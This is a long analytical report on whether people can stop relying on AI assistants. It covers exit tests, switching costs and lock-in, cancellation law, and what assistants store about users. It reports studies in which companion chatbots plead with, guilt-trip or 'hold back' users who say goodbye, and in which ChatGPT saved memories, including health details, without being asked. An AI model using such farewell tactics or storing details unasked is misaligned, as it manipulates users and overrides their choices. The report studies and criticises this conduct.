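# Reversibility and Exit as a Test for Healthy Reliance on AI Assistants

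## What it means to be able to stop relying on an assistant

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model, answers its user in ordinary language and carries out tasks on request. People use assistants to write letters, plan their weeks and get advice, and some turn to them for comfort. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 10 percent of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent used them for companionship. As such use becomes habitual, users and designers need a way to tell healthy reliance from unhealthy reliance. Under one proposal, which this report calls the exit test, reliance on an assistant is legitimate if the person could stop and still manage. "Legitimate" here means morally acceptable, not merely lawful.

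The proposal is appealing partly because it doesn't limit use, so someone can talk to an assistant all day and still pass the test. But "could stop" can mean many different things.

### What an assistant does, and for whom

Present-day assistants do more than converse. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps material from one session to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved details, standing instructions, stored files and the content of connected services such as Gmail. A user who connects an outside account can also have ChatGPT search it and, in some services, create or change things there. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives. A setting controls how often ChatGPT asks permission, ranging from every time to a level at which, for some accounts, supported actions may run without another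 confirmation.

Google's assistant, Gemini, works similarly. It can use a user's mail, calendar, contacts and photos. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists inferring how the user is related to the people in the photos as one use of them. Southern's *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google added the calendar to its search engine's AI mode, which can now enter events and take the user's schedule into account when answering.

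An assistant's abilities to converse, store information and act on a person's behalf all affect what happens when she stops using it. If she only chats with it, she loses a conversation partner. If it has also stored two years of her affairs and runs errands in her accounts, she also loses the place where she keeps her records and the help with her errands, some of which may be half done.

Ana, an invented case, is a self-employed translator who lives alone. For two years she has used one assistant for four things. It drafts her letters to clients, mostly quotes and reminders about unpaid invoices. It reads her incoming mail and puts deadlines into her calendar. She fell ill around the time she started using it, and she dictates an illness diary, which it condenses to one page before each visit to the specialist. On nights when she cannot sleep, she talks to it.

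Ana clearly relies on the assistant, because she uses it regularly for these things and plans on its being there. Dependence is reliance that she could not end without serious loss or failure to function. The number of hours she spends with the assistant does not show whether she depends on it, just as using a dishwasher every day does not show that someone could not wash a plate.

Researchers do not all use these words this way, which makes their findings easy to misread. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 software practitioners, distinguishes dependence, overreliance and addiction. Dependence here means that people build a tool into their routine because it is useful, mostly keep voluntary control, and can usually reverse the habit by deciding to. This describes Ana's ordinary reliance. Overreliance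 means trusting a system beyond its capabilities, and addiction means compulsive use despite bad consequences. Neither is the same as being unable to stop. Ana might send the assistant's letters without reading them, which would be overreliance, and still be able to write them herself.

Ordinary users apply the word "dependent" even more broadly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on it but did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Participants associated dependence with constant use, efficiency and handing tasks over, all of which are compatible with being able to stop easily. They also mentioned losing abilities, which does affect stopping, because a person who has lost a skill can no longer fall back on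 it. On the whole, though, a user's statement that they are dependent is decent evidence that they rely heavily on the chatbot, but weak evidence about whether they could stop.

Nguyen and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful for Ana's nights. They define emotional reliance as how far a person looks to an AI for comfort and for help in steadying her feelings, and they do not treat it as a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. Their annotators read 114 conversations from the companion services Character.AI and Replika and found at least one behavior linked to overreliance in 63.2 percent of them, but observable harm in only 10.5 percent. Exclusive reliance is the closest to having no exit, because the person has no other source of comfort. A person who relies on the AI compulsively may have other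 sources but be unable to bring herself to use them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing dependence in the sense that matters for Ana. Its scale for rating real conversations runs from users who function normally without access to the assistant to users who cannot function at all without it.

### Two forms of the test

Exit means no longer relying on an assistant. The term comes from economics. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes two active responses to an organization that disappoints. A person can choose exit and take her business elsewhere, or choose voice and stay to complain in the hope of improvement. For assistants, exit needs a slightly broader meaning, because a user may switch to something that isn't a business, such as a notebook, or drop the task.

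The exit test comes in two forms, and people who like the idea tend to slide from one to the other.

- **Necessary form:** Ana's reliance is legitimate *only if* she could stop.
- **Sufficient form:** Ana's reliance is legitimate *whenever* she could stop.

Driving shows the difference between a necessary and a sufficient condition. A license is necessary for driving lawfully on a public road, but it is not sufficient, because a licensed driver may be drunk. Being drunk is sufficient to make a drive unlawful but not necessary, since a sober driver can break the law by speeding.

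Under the necessary form, Ana's reliance is illegitimate if she cannot stop. If she can stop, she has avoided one ground for complaint, but her reliance could still be illegitimate for other reasons. Under the sufficient form, her reliance is legitimate if she can stop, and the question stays open if she cannot. Someone who holds both forms believes that reliance is legitimate exactly when the person can stop, which is a much bolder claim than either form alone.

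Refuting the necessary form of the test does not refute the sufficient form, or vice versa, because each requires a different counterexample. A critic can refute the necessary form, which says that reliance is healthy only if the person can end it, with one case of reliance that nobody could end but that is still fine. To refute the sufficient form, which says that reliance is healthy if the person can end it, the critic needs a case that is easy to end but still objectionable, perhaps because it has done damage that leaving cannot repair, or because the person would not approve of it after informed thought.

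### The right to leave and the ability to leave

If "could stop" means only having a legal right to stop, the condition is almost trivial to meet. Ana can cancel her subscription this evening, disconnect her mail account in the settings, and delete what the assistant has stored. If that right were enough, nearly every user of every assistant would pass the test, and it would hardly distinguish between them.

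Political theorists have discussed this problem in arguments about marriages and jobs. In *Exit Left*, Robert Taylor (2017) works in the republican tradition, which understands freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. He argues that the ability to leave is the best protection against such power, but that a formal right to leave is not enough. Liberal divorce laws give a wife that right, but if her husband intimidates her, or if leaving means unemployment and poverty, she may stay and the abuse may continue. For Taylor, exit protects her only if it is legally enabled, economically feasible and a loss to the would-be abuser. The exit test for assistants needs the first two conditions, which determine whether she can leave at all, while the third concerns her leverage over the other party. The abstract of *I'm Outta Here* (2021), published in *Ethical Theory and Moral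 Practice*, similarly treats rights of exit and low exit costs together as protection against dependence.

Exit is effective, then, when a person could bear the difficulty and loss of leaving. Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, defines dependence partly by these exit costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates his early view with a worker who can easily get an equally good job, and who therefore has low exit costs and depends very little on the present one. On this account, dependence is a matter of degree. Ana's dependence on the assistant would vary with how hard it would be for her to leave, and an observer could learn very little about that from the provider's terms of service.

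### Four things to settle before asking

Even "effective exit" is too vague to apply to Ana until someone specifies what she would turn to instead of the assistant, for how long, how well she would have to manage, and how much difficulty she could be expected to accept during the change.

Ana could leave her assistant by moving to a rival assistant, turning to other people, doing the thing herself, or going without it. Whether the rival counts as an exit depends on the worry behind the test. It is a good exit if the worry is that one company has too much hold over her, but it changes little if the worry is that she is losing her skills or her friends. Taylor quotes Adam Smith on the tradesman who lives off a hundred or a thousand customers and is therefore "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them," though he still depends on having customers. Ana is in the tradesman's position with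 her several dozen clients, but she has only one assistant. Signing up with three would make her independent of each provider while leaving her as reliant on assistants as before.

Duration matters too, and a longer stop is not always harder. If the assistant goes down for an afternoon and a client moves a deadline forward in that time, Ana could miss the message and lose the job. If she had known a month ahead that she was stopping for good, she would have gone back to checking her own mail and seen the message. At night, however, a longer stop is harder for her. One night without the assistant is only unpleasant, but after a month she may be in poor shape. A finding about whether someone can stop for one period therefore does not carry over to other periods.

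Then there is the standard for "managing". Three baselines are in play, and they give very different tests.

The most demanding baseline is that the user could stop and do *as well as now*. Almost anything worth using fails it if the user can't switch to a rival, because there is little point in having something whose loss would leave you no worse off. If the test made meeting this baseline necessary for healthy reliance, it would count reliance on spectacles as unhealthy. Lovett's worker, who can find a job "just as good", does meet the baseline, but there are often dozens of jobs of the same kind, while Ana's assistant has two years of her life in it and no such replacements.

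*As well as before she began* sounds fairer. It requires only that the assistant leave Ana no worse off than she was before, and it catches a loss that a lower standard would miss. If she used to write excellent letters and can now manage only passable ones, she might well resent the change. The weakness is that other things also change over two years. Ana was healthy then, and her clients, who now get answers within the hour, may no longer be willing to wait until evening. If we compare her with how she was before, we blame the assistant for her illness and her clients' impatience as well as for whatever it actually did.

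The remaining option, *adequately*, fits the definition of dependence best, since serious loss and failure to function are both failures to reach an adequate level. But somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. For Ana, it might mean earning enough for the rent, delivering on time, giving her doctor an accurate history, and sleeping well enough to work. Reasonable people will draw the line elsewhere, and Ana herself will draw it differently on different days.

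The last requirement is that Ana can bear the one-time transition between stopping and settling into the new arrangement. For a freelancer, much of the burden is unpaid time. Some of it is distress, and for a compulsive user distress may be most of it. What a person can bear depends on her savings, health and companionship. A better-off translator with the same subscription, settings and history of use might have an effective exit when Ana does not. Effective exit therefore depends on the person and her circumstances, so inspecting the software alone could not establish it.

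### The test in one line

Fix the period first, say "for good". Let *d* stand for a destination, *V(d)* for how well life goes after the move to *d*, and *T(d)* for the one-time cost of getting there. Let *M* be the minimum that counts as managing and *L* the most that anyone could reasonably expect the person to bear. Then:

> Exit exists if, for some destination *d*, *V(d)* ≥ *M* and *T(d)* ≤ *L*.

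A single alternative has to meet both conditions. In conversation, it is easy to make the mistake of citing a different alternative for each one. For example, Ana could hire a human secretary, who would do the work very well, but she cannot afford one. She could also drop the task without spending anything, but that would ruin her. Ana has no exit, because each of these options meets only one condition.

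The test uses separate thresholds for the burden of leaving, *T*, and the value of life afterward because subtracting one from the other can hide a bad month. If life afterward is better than tolerable, its value adds up over the years and eventually outweighs any one-time loss. Ana would then count as free to leave even if leaving meant losing her apartment. A separate limit on *T* prevents that result.

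A person is dependent when every destination fails the formula, because either life there falls below the minimum or getting there is too hard. This holds when *M* is set at the adequate level. If *M* is set at "as well as now", a person might fail the formula when all they would lose is some convenience. Raising *M* or lowering *L* can only remove exits, and adding a destination can only create them. Two people who disagree about Ana can therefore check whether they disagree about her life, about where to set *M* and *L*, or about whether a rival assistant counts as a destination.

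*V* and *T* look like numbers but mostly are not, because unpaid days and lonely nights have no common unit. The formula helps keep the questions separate, but people still have to do the judging.

### Ana's four uses

Suppose Ana could bear eight unpaid working days in total, so *L* is eight days. We also assume she is stopping for good, and we ignore rival assistants for now.

The letters would be easy for her to write without the assistant, because she writes for a living. She would need about a day to put together a set of templates, and after that she would spend perhaps two hours a week more than she does now. She would meet the adequate baseline, and also the earlier one, since she used to write all her letters herself. She would fall short only of the "as well as now" baseline, because of the extra two hours a week.

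For scheduling, the assistant has been picking deadlines out of her mail. She cannot be sure which ones it has entered, so she would need two days to go through the correspondence and check. After that she could use an ordinary calendar, as she did for years. She can therefore stop relying on the assistant for scheduling if she gets some warning, but an outage on a busy afternoon would leave her no time to check.

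Ana can record new symptoms in a notebook instead of with the assistant, but her old diary entries are harder to move. Her specialist wants to compare this winter with last winter, and last winter's entries are spread over several hundred conversations. If she has to find them and copy them out, that might take six days. She can still stop relying on the assistant, but the work is close to the most she can manage. It would be too much if she had been ill slightly longer or had slightly less money.

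At night, Ana can read or lie still and wait. That gets her through some nights, but several bad ones in a row leave her unable to work. The friend she used to call has moved nine time zones away and has a baby. She could call a helpline, but she is not in crisis and would feel that she was keeping someone else off the line. None of these options reaches the minimum, so she has no exit on her own or through other people. A rival assistant would be available at three in the morning. The first weeks would feel strange because she would have to explain her illness from the beginning, but suppose she could tolerate that. Whether she has an exit then depends entirely on whether switching to a rival counts as one.

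| Use | As well as before she began | Adequately | As well as now | Adequately, if a rival assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client letters | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Scheduling | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Illness diary | no fair comparison: she was healthy | yes, narrowly | no | yes |
| Talking at night | no fair comparison: she was healthy | no | no | yes |

So Ana is dependent on her assistant for some things and not for others. She relies on it for her letters, but at night she depends on it, at least as far as human company and her own resources are concerned. A defender of the necessary form would have to object to her use of it at night, but would have no objection to her using it for letters.

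But testing each use separately can miss the difficulty of losing them all at once. Ana would need one day to stop using the assistant for letters, two for the schedule and six for the diary. Each takes less than eight days, but together they take nine. She could give up any one or two of these uses, but not all three at once, as she would have to if the provider closed her account. The more things a person uses the same assistant for, the less they can infer from separate tests about whether they could manage without it.

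### Ending the arrangement and undoing what happened under it

Everything so far concerns whether Ana can end the arrangement. Whether anyone can undo what the assistant did in the meantime is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse because "reversible" can describe both.

Ana can stop using the assistant for letters without being able to undo the effects of those she has already sent. Suppose that last spring the assistant drafted a curt refusal to a client of ten years, Ana sent it because she was tired, and the client left. Switching back to writing her own letters would take her a day's work, but it wouldn't bring the client back. Sharma and colleagues found real users in roughly this position, who had sent messages drafted by an assistant and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." The stakes can be higher when money is involved. OpenAI describes plugins that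 let some users in the United States make asset trades inside ChatGPT, explicitly confirming each one. Disconnecting the plugin afterwards does not reverse a trade that the broker has executed.

Disconnecting an app from an assistant also leaves records behind. OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT, this ends future access to the app, but past conversations that already used its content remain. Google similarly warns that disconnecting an app from Gemini does not delete anything from the separate Gemini activity log, which the user has to clear herself.

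The formula handles such leftovers poorly. A lost client makes Ana poorer by the same amount whether she leaves or stays. If the loss pushed her income below *M*, the formula as written would yield "no exit", even though she would lose nothing more by leaving. Capping *M* at her current level would fix this, but the lost client would then drop out of the calculation, and her exit would be rated as if the letter had never gone out.

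A use can also be easy to reverse but hard to exit. Nothing Ana has told the assistant at three in the morning commits her to anything. No letter went out, no money moved, and she could delete those conversations. But of her four uses of the assistant, this is the only one she cannot give up without another assistant to go to.

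## Switching costs: how leaving becomes expensive

If another assistant counts as an alternative, Ana has one for her nighttime use and for her other three uses. Switching would still take time and effort and cause discomfort, but only once. Economists call this a switching cost, and they have worked out in some detail what a company can do to a customer who faces one.

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment with one seller that they would have to repeat with another. His examples include closing a bank account and learning a new software package. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, add that the cost may be psychological, since people come to prefer a product because they have already chosen it. Ana has built up two years of such investment in her assistant, including everything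 it has stored about her.

### When it pays to stay

Ana uses assistant A, which has a rival, B. A is worth $50 a month to her, meaning she would pay up to that much rather than go without it. B is a little better and worth $55 a month. Each charges $20 a month. Switching would cost her $120 once, and she compares her options over the next year.

> Staying: 12 × (50 − 20) = 360
>
> Leaving: 12 × (55 − 20) − 120 = 300

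So she stays, although B is the better product and she knows it. B's advantage comes to $60 over the year, which is half of what the move costs. More generally, if a rival offers *g* more per month after its price, the user looks *n* months ahead, and switching costs *s*, she stays as long as

> *n* × *g* < *s*

Lock-in means staying for this reason. Because staying beats leaving by $60, A could charge her almost $5 a month more before she had any reason to go. It could also keep the price at $20 and let the service get worse until it was worth only $45 to her. Farrell and Klemperer argue more generally that a company can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices. Quality is also harder than price to write into a contract.

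If switching costs fall to $30, switching is worth $390 to her, so she leaves. To keep her, A would have to offer another $30 of value over the year, for instance by cutting its price by a little more than $2.50 a month.

Ana's choice also depends on how far ahead she looks. Over three years B's advantage adds up to $180, which is more than the $120 cost of switching, so she would move today if she considered all three years. But if she considers only the next twelve months each January, she will stay every time, and after three years she will be $60 worse off than if she had moved at the start. This also assumes that she acts on her calculation. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) models customers who keep putting off the switch and often fail to move to a better option after signing up, so they put little downward pressure on the price they pay. Even a $30 switching cost might be enough to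 keep such customers from leaving.

None of this makes Ana dependent, because moving would cost her $120, far less than the eight unpaid working days she could bear. The exit test compares the cost of moving with what she can bear, but how much A can overcharge her depends on how that cost compares with what she would gain by moving. A company can therefore overcharge a user by nearly $60 a year even when she passes the exit test comfortably.

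### Cheap for newcomers, dear for regulars

One might expect fierce rivalry between AI companies to protect Ana. Mostly it protects people who have not chosen yet.

Farrell and Klemperer's core model has two companies with identical products and costs, one customer and two periods. Neither company can commit in the first period to a price for the second. Suppose the customer, Ana, costs either company $200 a year to serve, and switching companies costs her $120. In the second year, the company that has her can charge just under $320, because its rival must charge at least $200 to break even and Ana would pay another $120 to switch. Both companies anticipate that profit and compete for it in the first year, which drives the opening price down to $80. Ana pays $400 over the two years, which is what it costs to serve her.

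The same competition therefore produces both the introductory bargain and the later bad deal. The company gives newcomers money that it expects to take back. A defender of the companies can fairly point out that, in this model, nobody loses over the whole relationship.

Farrell and Klemperer think that real markets seldom work so well. A company may spend the expected profit on advertising, which does nothing for the customer, instead of on a discount. Very low opening prices also attract people who take the offer and leave, which limits how low those prices can go. When customers want to buy several things from one seller, a specialist struggles to enter the market. An app that was better than A only at summarizing illness diaries would have trouble winning Ana over, because she likes having her diary, mail and letters in one place.

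Many sellers charge old and new customers the same price, which is a compromise between a low price that would attract new customers and a high price that would exploit existing ones. A company with a large customer base gains more from overcharging it than from winning new customers, so it sets a higher price and slowly loses share to smaller rivals. Farrell and Klemperer call this the fat-cat effect. It gives start-ups some room to grow, but the market leader's existing customers pay more.

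On balance, they conclude that switching costs usually raise prices, though they know of no convincing evidence on profits outside the laboratory. Arie and Grieco, in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, are less sure and describe a short-run effect that can lower prices. Ana's case shows how that might happen. B can win her this year only by charging her less than $15 a month, so her switching cost gives B a reason to cut its price.

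Farrell and Klemperer report some surprising estimates of these costs. A study of American breakfast cereals put the implicit cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the data. Another study put the cost of switching banks in the Norwegian loan market at about 4 percent of the loan. These figures are best treated as rough, since the studies assume that customers never think about future prices. The case of US toll-free numbers is more telling. When businesses became able to keep their number while changing phone company, the largest company cut its prices substantially. A phone number is much simpler to transfer than two years of an assistant's work, but the mechanism is the same as in Ana's sum: customers who can leave cheaply get better terms even if they stay.

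### What the $120 consists of

Ana would have to learn how to word requests to B. Farrell and Klemperer note that a customer incurs a learning cost only once, so if Ana knew both assistants, she could return to A without relearning it, and the two companies would have to compete for her. Other costs return with every move. She would have to give B access to her mail and calendar, set up again each task that runs when a message arrives, and probably keep both assistants running for two weeks to make sure she missed no deadlines. She would also have to cancel A, which might take one click or an hour of menus and special offers, and her nights would feel strange for a while.

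Adding all this up in dollars is artificial. Each figure represents what she would pay to avoid that part of the move.

| Part of the move | Ana's figure | Would it remain if A made leaving as easy as possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use B | $10 | yes |
| Strange first weeks at night | $20 | yes |
| Rebuilding automatic tasks and permissions | $70 | no, if A let her export them in a form B could read |
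| Cancelling A | $20 | no |

The last column is based on the work of the political philosopher Brian Barry, who sorted the costs of leaving a religious or cultural community in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Some are intrinsic, as when a believer who leaves her church loses its sacraments, which no government could prevent. Others are losses that nobody has a right to inflict, as when fellow believers who employ her dismiss her for leaving. Barry placed the loss of friends between these two kinds. It hurts her, but her friends have a right to stop seeing her.

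Intrinsic switching costs are a poor reason to object to reliance. Ana would miss A at night because A is good at keeping her company. If that counted against her reliance, her use of A would become less legitimate as A got better at comforting her, and a duller assistant would be healthier just because it was dull. This reasoning doesn't apply to imposed costs, which make leaving worse without making staying any better.

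Some switching costs are hard to classify as either intrinsic or created by the provider. Ana's $70 for rebuilding looks intrinsic, since any new assistant needs setting up, but much of it might vanish if A stored her tasks in a common format. Farrell and Klemperer advise regulators to look closely at powerful companies that choose to have switching costs when making their products compatible would be no more expensive. This suggests a test: imagine that A had made leaving as easy as it could without making the service worse. The costs Ana would still bear are intrinsic, and A is responsible for the rest. She would still bear $30, and at that cost she moves to B.

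Companies sometimes create switching costs on purpose. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit. Farrell and Klemperer add that Gillette and its rivals tried to make blades that would fit each other's razors, and razors that would take only their own blades. An AI assistant company would be doing the same if it offered an excellent tool for importing users' tasks from competitors but no tool for exporting them.

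But the source of a switching cost doesn't affect whether Ana could leave. If her first weeks with B were so bad that she could not work, she would be stuck, even though no company had done anything to keep her. It is probably most sensible to treat an imposed cost of any size as a fair complaint against the provider, and to count an intrinsic cost against the reliance only when it is more than the person could bear.

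### Replies to a goodbye

A company can add to the emotional loss of leaving, even though this seems the most intrinsic switching cost. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how chatbots in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, respond when a user says goodbye.

One study of three collections of chatbot conversations found that between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell, depending on the collection. Among the longest conversations, more than half did. So a company often gets clear notice that a user is about to leave.

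For the main audit, De Freitas and his colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two raters judged each final reply. Some replies told the user that he was leaving too soon, some pleaded, some hinted at a secret, and some described the chatbot physically holding him back. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used at least one such tactic. The shares were 13.5 percent on Chai, 26.5 percent on Character.ai, 31 percent on Replika, 57 percent on Talkie and 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, produced none. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the number was far larger than the team had anticipated.

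In an experiment to test whether the tactics work, 1,161 US adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a purpose-built chatbot, sent a prewritten goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
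| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (described in text) | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the last reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt had no measurable effect, though a first chat with an unfamiliar bot is a poor test for it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

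In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to give up such an app, on a scale up to 100. The neutral reply scored 46, pleading 70 and grabbing 74. The "one more thing" reply scored 43, no different from neutral. Pleading and grabbing may therefore drive customers away, but the "one more thing" reply, which holds them longest, appears not to.

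The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement up to 14 times, sounds more alarming than three extra messages and eighty seconds, which is too little to count in Ana's calculation. The experiments also measured how people end a conversation, which is different from ending a subscription. Their participants had no history with the chatbot, whereas Ana's situation involves two years of nightly use. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT, so their results don't show how an assistant like Ana's would reply.

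The study does help identify which switching costs are imposed. Flourish shows that an app can offer companionship without pleading, so the pleading is an imposed cost. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers wrote the tactics into the apps' instructions or the tactics emerged from training, but a company that can remove them and doesn't is responsible either way.

### Rules on cancelling

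No federal rule in the United States currently requires every subscription to be as easy to cancel as it was to start. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted such a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but an appeals court struck it down because the agency had not completed a required economic analysis, as Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) explains. The FTC started over in March 2026 by requesting public comment, including on parts of the 2024 rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). A rule from 1973 is still in force, but Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) explains that it applies to product-of-the-month plans.

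In the meantime, the FTC sues under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices and under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers of recurring subscriptions to offer a simple way to stop the charges. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, reports a suit filed on October 2, 2026 against a contact lens retailer, partly over its disclosure of how to cancel automatic refills. Cities can set stricter rules, and New York City has required since October 1 that cancelling be as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

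These laws apply because of the recurring charge, whatever the product, so they cover paid AI assistants just as they cover contact lens subscriptions. They don't help people who use a free assistant, because there is no charge to stop.

Since June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 has required companies that sell to consumers through a website or app to provide an online function for withdrawing from the contract. But the right to withdraw normally lasts only fourteen days, and Ana signed up two years ago. To end her subscription, she would have to look to national law. Germany, for example, has required a cancellation button on websites since 2022. She also might not count as a consumer, because EU law looks at the main purpose of a contract that serves both business and private life, and much of her use of the assistant is for her translation business.

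Pleading with users as they say goodbye falls under different rules. De Freitas and colleagues think the tactics fit the FTC's description of "dark patterns" (designs that undermine a user's choice) and the EU AI Act's language on manipulation. But the Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and an eighty-second delay would hardly qualify.

Even a perfect cancellation law would remove only $20 of Ana's $120 switching cost. Leaving would then be worth $320 over the year, compared with $360 for staying, so she would stay with A. If A instead had to let her take her automatic tasks with her, the switching cost would fall by $70 and leaving would be worth $370, so she would leave.

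## Personal context held by the assistant

Ana's $120 covered the work of setting up assistant B and the unfamiliarity of her first weeks with it, but not what she would leave behind with assistant A. After two years, A has her illness diary, the names and habits of several dozen clients, and a description of Ana that she has never read in full. These are examples of accumulated context, which is whatever an assistant has stored or inferred about a user and whatever the user has set it up to do. Portability is the ability to take that context to another service in a usable form.

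The personal context an assistant holds, often called "memory", comes in layers, some of which are much easier to move than others.

### The layers

| Layer | How it arises | Can Ana see and correct it? | Can she use it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | She talks to the assistant | She sees everything and can delete chats | Yes, as a downloaded file |
| Saved facts | She asks the assistant to keep a detail, or it does so unasked | Yes, one by one | Yes, by copying the list |
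| Inferred profile | A background process condenses many chats | She sees and corrects a summary | Only as a description that the assistant writes |
| Standing instructions | She writes them | Yes | Yes, by copying them |
| Project files | She uploads them, or the assistant produces them | Yes | Yes, but often only by moving them herself |
| Account connections | She grants access | Yes, in the settings | No, she has to grant access again |
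| Her own habits | Practice | Only in part | They go with her, but may not suit B |

ChatGPT's memory is moving from saved facts toward an inferred profile. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of short notes that the user could read line by line. In June 2026, the company began replacing the list with the system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. A background process now goes through many conversations and keeps rewriting a description of the user. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that she went.

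The new system probably works better, since notes in the old one became outdated. But the user now sees only a summary of the description, and OpenAI says that the summary may omit details. Ana can correct only what the summary shows. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT will refer to the subject less often, but the chat or email it came from is not deleted. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

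In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complained about the change. The user had used the list of saved memories to configure ChatGPT, and it was a big part of why they chose ChatGPT over Anthropic's Claude. So a user can be locked in by a feature that the provider later changes.

ChatGPT and Claude can both keep a separate memory for each project, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted with approval. This would keep Ana's client work apart from her nighttime chats, but she would have to collect her context from several places before leaving, because a chat outside such a project cannot draw on the conversations inside it.

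She loses very little information by disconnecting her accounts. Her mail stays in her mailbox, and if she reconnects them, she only has to renew the assistant's permission to read it.

Ana's own habits are easy to overlook. She has learned that A writes too warmly to law firms unless she tells it not to, and that "the usual reminder" produces her second letter about an unpaid invoice. The phrase works only because A has stored what she means by it. If she switched to B, she would find out how many such phrases she uses when B started asking what they meant.

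### Who decides what an assistant stores

The best evidence on what this memory contains comes from Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from the United States and Europe, each with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The participants requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them.

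The histories recorded each time ChatGPT updated its saved memory. The researchers found 2,050 such entries, from 65 of the 80 people, and searched the message just before each one for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that". Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed such a request. ChatGPT initiated the other 96 percent.

A word search misses requests that people phrase differently, so the true share of automatic entries may be a little lower, though a second study suggests it isn't much lower. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in several languages, allowed for typing errors, and still classed more than 95 percent of memory entries as automatic.

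Dash and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort the entries by content. Fifty-two percent contained something psychological, most often a wish or a goal. In one entry, ChatGPT had recorded, possibly without being asked, that the user relied heavily on its advice because of money trouble and poor access to doctors.

Health information appeared in the stored memories of 35 percent of participants, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save such details unless the user asked. The labels for types of information are less reliable than the count of who started each entry, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on the legal categories of personal data only 74 percent of the time.

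The paper's headline accuracy result is that 84 percent of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure is based on word overlap, which is a generous measure because a long history will contain most common words. It also counts earlier memories as part of the history, so one mistaken entry could lend support to the next. In a more informative check, GPT-4o rated 77 percent of entries as stated or paraphrased from the user's words, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, and 9 percent as having weak support or none. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that he liked Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o was not given.

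All of this describes the older list of saved facts. For many users, a background process has since replaced that list. It condenses more material and shows less of it, so there is little reason to expect that users now decide more about what is saved.

The result means that Ana cannot list what she would lose by leaving, because she never chose most of it. Her illness also makes errors more serious. Zaman and Hoque found that memory entries tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses, so if she mentioned a bad week of headaches last spring, the profile might describe her as having migraine.

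### Getting context out and putting it in

ChatGPT users on personal accounts can download their chat history as a ZIP file. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. People who use ChatGPT through an employer's Business or Enterprise workspace cannot export from their settings. Google offers downloads of Gemini chats, uploads and generated media through its general export service, and Claude also has an export button.

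It is unclear whether ChatGPT's file contains the saved facts. MemoryPlugin, a company that sells a tool for moving them, says it doesn't. But Zaman and Hoque found memory updates scattered through the conversations in files that donors had downloaded this way. So there may be no tidy list, but as of February 2026 a patient person could have reconstructed one.

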